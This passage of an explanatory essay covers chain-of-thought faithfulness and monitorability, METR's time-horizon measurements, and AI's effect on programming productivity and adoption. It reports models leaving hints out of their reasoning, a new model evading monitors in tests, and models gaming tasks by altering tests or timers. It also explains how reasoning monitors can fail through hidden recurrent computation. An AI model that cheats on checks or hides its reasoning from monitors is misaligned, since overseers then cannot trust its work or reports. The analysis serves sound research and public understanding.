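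Critics have found weaknesses in the hint test. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice with no hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. Some of the models in the hint test may likewise have reached the hinted answer by chance, so there was no influence to mention. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving something out is different from misreporting it, because a network's calculations may not translate neatly into a series of steps. The distinction is reasonable, but an overseer who needs to know about the hint still can't learn of it from steps that leave it out.

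The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful chains of thought on standard benchmark questions. Reasoning models also produced some, though fewer than other models.

### Retrieval or real work

Kambhampati has a theory that would explain many of these results. He told Quanta Magazine that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In his account, the chain of thought adds text to the model's input that makes a likely solution easier to predict, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory, and the exact words hardly matter. He also argues that describing the steps to a solution is harder for a language model than guessing the solution, so there is no reason to expect the description to be true.

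The theory fits the results with the dots and the shuffled mazes well. It fits Zhao and colleagues' deletion test less well, because if the words hardly mattered, which steps the researchers deleted should not matter so much.

The opposing view is that the text serves as working memory for problems too long for a single pass through the network, so it is most informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. On this view, some trace of the work must appear in the text, though not necessarily in plain English.

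METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple-choice options, so lucky guesses were unlikely. Some clues stated the answer, as Anthropic's hints had, and others required a calculation. METR also measured whether each model could work out the clue without writing out any steps.

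METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not use without written steps. It found three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. When the clue was simple, the chain often did not mention it. But another language model, which read the chain without knowing whether there had been a clue, still identified 99.3% of the runs that used one.

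That detector also raised a false alarm on 3.8% of the runs without a clue. If one run in 1,000 involved misconduct, then out of 100,000 runs the detector would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 3,800, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real. METR acknowledges that the detector's error rates may be too high for some uses. METR's prompts also told the models to use the clues, so the test poorly imitates a model that has something to hide.

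The two views conflict less than they seem to. A model can take a short step, such as favouring the answer a professor suggested, in a single pass without writing it down. Planning a sabotage or writing code to cheat a test takes many steps, and METR expects those to appear in the text. Many of the dangers that worry people most are of this second kind, but METR also gives the example of a model that judges job applicants by a protected characteristic and may never mention it.

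### Monitoring and GPT-6 Astra

The relevant property for safety is monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. A chain of thought can reveal misconduct even if it omits a great deal. For example, if a model can't fix a bug and writes that it will alter the test to pass anyway, a reader can catch the reward hacking before anyone looks at the code. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that this kind of monitoring helped its researchers reduce misconduct.

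In mid-2025 researchers from several AI companies and other organisations published a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author. METR listed ways this monitoring could fail: models might stop needing written steps for hard tasks, further training might turn the text into something other than natural language, or developers might adopt designs that don't use a chain of thought.

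A year later, monitorability did fall. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reproduces OpenAI's explanation that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its monitors in tests that instructed them to, but also that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, as monitorability falls, the chain of thought becomes weaker evidence for reassuring findings like this one.

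Press reports connect the fall to a technique called recurrent depth, or opaque recurrence. Instead of writing out an intermediate result, a recurrent model can send it straight back through its layers. *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that a leading model has around 100 layers, so four passes would be about 400 layers of calculation in sequence, without writing any extra words. The intermediate result is a list of thousands of numbers, and the science of interpreting such lists is still at an early stage.

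Recurrent depth therefore weakens the argument behind METR's reassuring result. Models had to write out their work on hard problems because those problems need sequential calculation. Filler dots add only parallel calculation, but recurrence adds sequential calculation inside the model. A little recurrence would let a model solve somewhat harder problems before it had to write out steps, and a lot could mean that it rarely had to.

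In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind Astra's better performance also makes the model reveal less of its reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch article, says Astra's use of recurrent depth is reportedly limited.

OpenAI has confirmed the fall in monitorability but has been less clear about whether Astra uses recurrent depth. Responding to the reports, Pachocki said that preserving chain-of-thought monitoring is "a core goal of our current research program", which neither confirms nor denies that Astra uses the technique. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше* reports that OpenAI called the use limited and said it did not plan to move entirely to unreadable reasoning. If that second-hand account is accurate,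 OpenAI has in effect admitted using recurrent depth. How much of the fall it caused would still be unknown, since other changes in training could also have contributed.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, said he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than its predecessors, but he worried that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence until monitoring stopped working. Several other experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared the precedent more than Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

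## The length of task that models can complete

The longer a model works without supervision, the more text an overseer has to read, and the more harm a missed mistake or act of sabotage can do. The dispute about risk therefore depends partly on the length of task that models can finish by themselves. METR, which also used clues to the answer to test models' chains of thought, publishes the best-known measure of this length. Forecasters use it to predict when models will be able to do work that takes a person weeks or months.

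### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions, and a program can score the result.
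2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. They have about five years of relevant experience on average.
3. It connects the model to a harness, which it first adjusts on a separate set of tasks, and runs the model six times on each task. That comes to roughly 1,000 runs.
4. It checks the runs for cheating and for failures caused by too small a token budget.
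5. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
6. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken by only those people who succeeded. If three people take 60, 90 and 240 minutes, METR multiplies the times and takes the cube root, which gives 109 minutes. The ordinary average is higher, at 130 minutes, because it gives more weight to the slowest time.

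The curve is a logistic function:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and H is the model's 50% horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly P falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from eight hours to 16.

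Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the task must be shorter than the 50% horizon by ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings. Since 2^2.31 = 4.96, the 80% horizon is 320 / 4.96, or about 64 minutes. On the same curve, the model has a 35% chance of completing a 640-minute task and a 20% chance of completing one that takes about 26 hours.

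The gap can be much wider in practice. METR first put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.4. A slope this shallow means the model fails a fair number of short tasks but also completes some very long ones.

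### What the hours mean

The hours indicate how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can work alone. When a model completes a task, it usually does so several times faster than a person would, partly because it writes code in one go and has less to look up.

The human testers used for comparison are also new to the project, so METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the code might need far less time for the same job. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in two hours.

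An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can replace a worker for a day, because most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can score. Separate short tasks don't add up to a long one, either. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault and the next step depends on what has already failed.

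Success rates vary a good deal between tasks of similar length, which the 50% figure does not show. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which was around its horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a task's length alone was not enough to tell which group it belonged to.

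### From minutes to hours

The figures below come from METR's measurements. The o1 figure is a rounded value from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Version of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 |
| o1 (full version) | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | as published in April 2026 |
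| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | after a correction in March 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added to the chart in May 2026 | at least 16 hours | at the limit of the task suite |

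METR changed the measure twice during this period. In January 2026, it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR attributed such differences mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

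The correction in March, by contrast, lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. It fixed a mistake METR had made with regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following chance variation too closely (METR, 2026). A 20% cut would lower Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 256.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave METR's first estimate of the trend. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, and had possibly grown faster from 2024. With the larger suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period but only 89 days for models released since 2024, which is about 17-fold growth a year. Any forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of starting date.

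An exponential curve fitted the original data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a specific date. METR has not used a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate the ceiling. An exponential is a reasonable description of past growth, but it does not rule out a ceiling.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* credits the gains mainly to models' greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better logical reasoning and tool use. This is consistent with the way errors compound over the steps of a long task. It also supports the claim that reasoning skill carries over to longer work, at least when the model can run its code and see what went wrong.

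### Few long tasks and few human times

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left that could set an upper limit on its ability. METR's estimate for the model was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

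By May, METR had warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, so nobody can use it to calculate a growth rate.

METR also had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the people timed were a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If they were unusually fast or slow, every time horizon METR calculated would be wrong.

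METR treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, added the uncertainty that comes from failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks nobody had completed. This made the models' confidence intervals 14% wider. Accounting for the people who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some skilled people fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

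The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected if the error affects all tasks alike, because the ratio between horizons stays the same. Multiplying horizons of 60 and 320 minutes by 2.3 gives 138 and 736, and the second is still 5.3 times the first. An error that grows with task length would change that ratio. For example, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers. Those testers' quick times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, so the true growth would be faster than METR's figure.

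Because of these problems, the data cannot reliably rank two recent models or show an acceleration over a few months. But the problems are too small to explain the whole rise. Even the low end of the range for Claude Opus 4.6, five hours, is about 86 times GPT-4's horizon three years earlier.

METR also found fast growth when it repeated the analysis on a different set of tasks, the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time there was under three months. That result deserves less weight now because OpenAI later found leaks in the benchmark.

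### When a model cheats

Cheating by models now creates more uncertainty than the human completion times. A model asked to make a program run faster might alter the timer instead, and the scoring software would record a success. METR looks for cheating with keyword searches, language models and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score.

Scoring a run in which the model cheated requires judgement. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved the task if the shortcut had not been there. Leaving the run out avoids both problems but discards data on the tasks for which METR has the least.

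Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 15, cheats in 15 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 25% if the cheats count as failures, 33% if they are excluded and 50% if they count as successes. With a slope of 0.6, these rates correspond to horizons of about 4.5, 7 and 16 hours.

The actual spread for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was far greater. METR's June 2026 post gave a 50% horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating, and METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings, which would take more than a year at recent rates of growth.

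The cheating also affects what a long time horizon implies for safety. A model that cheats at a long task may be very capable, but a customer can't rely on it to do the job. An overseer has reason to worry about a model that looks for ways around its instructions, whether or not METR counts the attempt as a success.

### The 50% bar

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks the chart causes needless alarm. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which a chart based on a 50% success rate does not address. Claude Mythos Preview may have reached the limit of METR's tasks at that rate, but it still had plenty of room to improve at 80% and more at 95%.

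The arithmetic supports his point about how much the required success rate matters. With the illustrative slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes has a 99% horizon of about a minute and a half. That figure is extrapolated from the curve, and nobody has measured it. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that broken tasks would distort the result. If the scoring program were wrong on 2% of tasks, even a perfect model would score 98%.

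The 80% horizon also rose, from 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Those figures come from different versions of the measure, but METR has found very similar growth rates at the two levels over the longer run. It expects the same at higher levels of reliability, though Marcus is right that nobody has the data to confirm this.

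Whether a 50% success rate is a low bar depends on how serious a failure is. Someone who can recognise a correct result can try again after a failure, but GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt, so more attempts would have raised the share it completed to only about two thirds.

Marcus also thinks that much of the recent improvement comes from conventional software around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results. METR tests a model together with the software around it, so its chart can't show how much each contributes or whether larger networks alone would continue the trend.

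### Tidy tasks

Witkin's broader complaint is that the tasks are too unlike real work for readers to learn much about it from the chart. METR itself listed several of the differences. A program must be able to score each task, which limits how open-ended the task can be. No task involves working with or competing against other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and a single mistake has severe consequences in very few of them.

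These differences tend to favour the models. METR's original study found that models did worse on messier tasks, and a follow-up found that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a project to accept.

The selection of tasks may also exaggerate the trend. METR (2026) acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. This is a sensible way to keep a test useful, but it tends to leave out work that models may not manage for a decade, so progress on the suite may be faster than progress on work in general.

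Horizons vary between fields. Those for mathematics are close to those for software, but METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceive images poorly. A model with a 320-minute horizon for software would have a horizon of only three to eight minutes for these tasks. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

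The measure may not work at all for some sets of tasks, because the point where the curve crosses 50% is meaningless if human time doesn't predict success. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark uses freelance programming jobs with real prices. A higher price should usually mean more hours of work, yet OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. METR doesn't explain this in its note.

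Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether models will replace large numbers of workers or endanger people. This is a fair warning against inferring job losses directly from the chart, but it goes too far for dangers that consist of well-defined technical tasks, such as those in cybersecurity, one of the fields METR tests.

The measure may understate what models can do when the specification is exceptionally clear. By early 2026, agents had written an imperfect C compiler and an imperfect web browser, projects that would take a person weeks or months and for which detailed standards and tests have long existed. Companies' figures for their own research tasks suggest that the measure may overstate what models can do on that work. Naam puts the 80% horizon at nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, although OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also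 reports rapid improvement.

### The update of November 2026

METR replaced its exhausted task suite with a new one, TH2, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements that day. TH2 includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks.

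The doubling time in the update is about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year (2 to the power of 12/3.6). This is much shorter than the seven months in METR's first paper but slightly longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models released since 2024. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that the doubling time keeps getting shorter, but it doesn't show that growth has slowed, because the tasks differ.

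At this rate, roughly one year after a model reaches a 16-hour horizon, a successor would be able to complete month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) half the time. In a 2025 paper, METR predicted that models would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if its results carried over to real work. The faster forecast depends on the same condition, and month-long projects are more likely than short ones to involve other people and changes of plan.

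METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, which matters because the update concerns AI research and development. Researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running, and they may not learn for months whether they chose well. Outsiders have little other evidence on this kind of work, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

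In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

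The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that no design was useful, unless METR's bar was lower than usefulness or the article overstated the failure. Either way, models seem to have improved at the task but to still be worse at it than METR's researchers want.

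These results can't give a growth rate comparable with the one for software, because the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" isn't measured in hours. People would have to make many more judgements to turn such grades into a reliable scale. The long rise in the time horizon is therefore good evidence that models can sustain their reasoning over hours of work when a program can check the result, but it doesn't show whether their judgement is improving at a similar rate.

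Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for tasks that are hard to verify.

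## How much of the gain reaches ordinary work

Most paid work is harder to verify than the tasks in METR's suite. Programming is still the best place to look for an effect on paid work, because programmers adopted language models early and keep dated records of nearly every change they make.

### Experiments with programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial for METR between February and June 2025 (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

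AI made the developers' tasks take 19% longer. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour in METR's tests, yet tools built on such models slowed experts working on their own projects. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools. The result may not hold for beginners or for people working on unfamiliar code, and the models used are now well out of date.

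METR started a second trial of newer AI tools in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

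Holding back a few tasks from an experiment can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. Over all ten tasks, it saves 22%. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving will be only 5%.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Using values deliberately chosen to favour a large effect, it arrives at a speed-up of about 20%, which is not meant as a best guess. This is still modest compared with the growth in time horizons over the same year.

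Surveys that ask developers how much faster they have become can't replace experiments, because the first group was so wrong about its own speed. METR now runs such surveys anyway and, in its May 2026 survey, calls them "flawed but useful" because they are cheap and cover questions it can't otherwise study.

### From written code to used software

A developer who writes code faster doesn't necessarily finish software faster. In most companies, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company through a "2x mandate", during which AI came to write about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

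The company coped by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. That share fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the volume of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, the number that went in without human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99 for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period.

The AI-written changes were larger, with a median of 66 lines against 41, and the company accepted them as often as the others. However, they took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, after the researchers adjusted for size. A larger study of 278,790 review conversations, which *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

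*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers who adopted tools that complete lines of code made 40% more commits (saved changes to a project). The cumulative gain was 140% with agents that work interactively and 180% with agents that work by themselves. But software releases rose by only about 30%. In four app marketplaces, the study found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use.

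They explain the shrinking gain by weak links, meaning the human steps between writing code and releasing it. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is very low. With equal weights for the two inputs, chosen here for illustration, the standard formula is:

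Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is output, A is the work that AI does and H is human effort, each starting at 1. The power of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by just 26%, because people would still have to do their part.

This limit depends on how companies divide the work. If AI also takes over reviewing and testing, as it partly did in the company with the mandate, fewer human steps remain to delay the rest. The flat figure for app use is also weaker evidence than it looks, since people have limited time for apps and a better app may replace another.

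Earlier tools also wrote a large share of code while raising output much less. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated functions in more than 30 million commits, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to the summary published with their data in 2026, this increased quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. A company's claim that AI writes most of its code is therefore a poor guide to how much more the company produces.

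### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies also have records of the real tasks their researchers give agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen since January, but that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

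In its November update, OpenAI reported that agents now completed nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues from these records that the best-known charts of AI progress are misleading. He puts the 80% horizon at nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, while estimates based on tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates imply, so the gap is widening. His evidence on growth comes from OpenAI alone because Google published figures for only one period.

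The last two rows give a rough check based on OpenAI's figures. They show the horizons from a curve of the kind METR uses, assuming that tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
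| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% agrees with Naam's, although he raised his to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The 80% horizon also appears to have grown slowly, by about 30% in seven months. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown by a factor of 3.9. These figures are only approximate, because each month's curve rests on two points and the 80% values lie far outside their range. But they suggest that Naam's case for slow growth depends heavily on choosing the 80% level.

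His comparison of the absolute lengths is stronger, but some of the gap comes from differences in measurement. The 33-fold gap relies on test-based figures extrapolated from a general index of model scores. METR's last measured 80% horizon was about four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. METR's testers were also new to the projects, and Naam notes that a specialist might work up to ten times as fast. A job listed as two hours in METR's suite could therefore take 12 minutes for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code.

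OpenAI's records have biases too. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026) reports the company's warning that changes in what researchers choose to delegate may explain part of the rise. Those changes could also lead the records to understate the gain, since people who trust their agents more may give them harder work. A task also counts as a failure here if a researcher had to step in once, even if the agent saved most of a day.

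Neither METR nor the forecasters Naam criticises appear to have replied to him directly. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had already described an error in the opposite direction in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She guessed in January that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. She was forecasting test results, so her error doesn't address Naam's complaint that the tests are too tidy. METR shares some of that concern, and in the title of its November update it described capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

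The best evidence against Naam comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project, one of the groups Naam criticises, shortened its timelines after reading the report. Naam objects to the report's redactions and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs.

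Unreliable agents can still speed up research if people run several at once and keep the good results. According to Infobae, two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at the same time during busy periods. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 respondents preferred the latest model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Yet the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra said that every central idea came from people. One of them said that OpenAI's coding agent had contributed key insights to the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

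These records therefore count against the claim that the gains disappear outside tests.

### Adoption, revenue and a possible bubble

Most businesses have adopted AI more slowly than OpenAI's researchers, who are not typical users. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue are expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit has stayed at 37%.

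The laboratories' sales have grown much faster. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, compared with more than $20 billion in 2025.

Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, says that people who regard AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators to the views of people in the industry. Market indicators have the advantage of reflecting money that people have risked, but they measure ability poorly. Customers may pay for a product because they hope it will help or fear falling behind. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, but this doesn't show that research became 62% faster. Revenue can also fall while ability grows, for example if competition lowers a model's price faster than its use increases.

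Share prices are further removed from ability, because they reflect expected profits, interest rates and confidence in a company's managers. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that the market fell so far in November 2026 that President Trump intervened to reinstate the head of the chip company Nvidia. This was around the time Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. The proof was no less valid after prices fell, but it did not show that the shares had been worth their earlier price.

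An investment bubble forms when buyers pay more for assets than the eventual profits justify. AI companies could be in one even if their models do everything the companies claim. A company that borrows to build data centres can fail if customers arrive two years late or rivals sell equally good models for less.

After a crash, the trained models would still exist as files, and the chips to run them would still work and might become cheaper. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, but trains kept running on the lines they had paid for. A crash would make it harder to fund the next generation of models, but it would not remove abilities that people already have, least of all from those who have downloaded an open model to their own machines.

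### Why work is harder than tests

Instructions at work are seldom as complete as those in METR's tasks, and the results are harder to judge. A manager may ask for a "cleaner" report without knowing what that means until they see one. OpenAI's success rates fit this explanation, since the state of a training run is usually easier to check than the quality of a new component of a large software system. But the two jobs also differ in difficulty, so the rates don't isolate the effect of unclear instructions and hard-to-judge results.

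Missing context causes problems even when the goal is clear. The developers in METR's first trial had years of knowledge about why their projects were built as they were, most of which nobody had written down. A model lacks this knowledge and may repeat a mistake that the team fixed long ago.

Unreliable work also takes time to check, because it can look finished. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, citing OpenAI's update, reports that apparently complete assignments sometimes contain errors that need a lot of correction. Suppose a job takes a person three hours, an agent gets it right 46% of the time, and the person redoes every failure from the start. If checking takes half an hour, the average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the job without the agent.

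Companies also have to change who does what. A firm that doubles the speed of its programmers gains little until it reorganises testing, approvals and customer support around them. That takes negotiation and usually some failed attempts. OpenAI has made small changes of this kind. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments. Attendance fell as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team ended its sessions.

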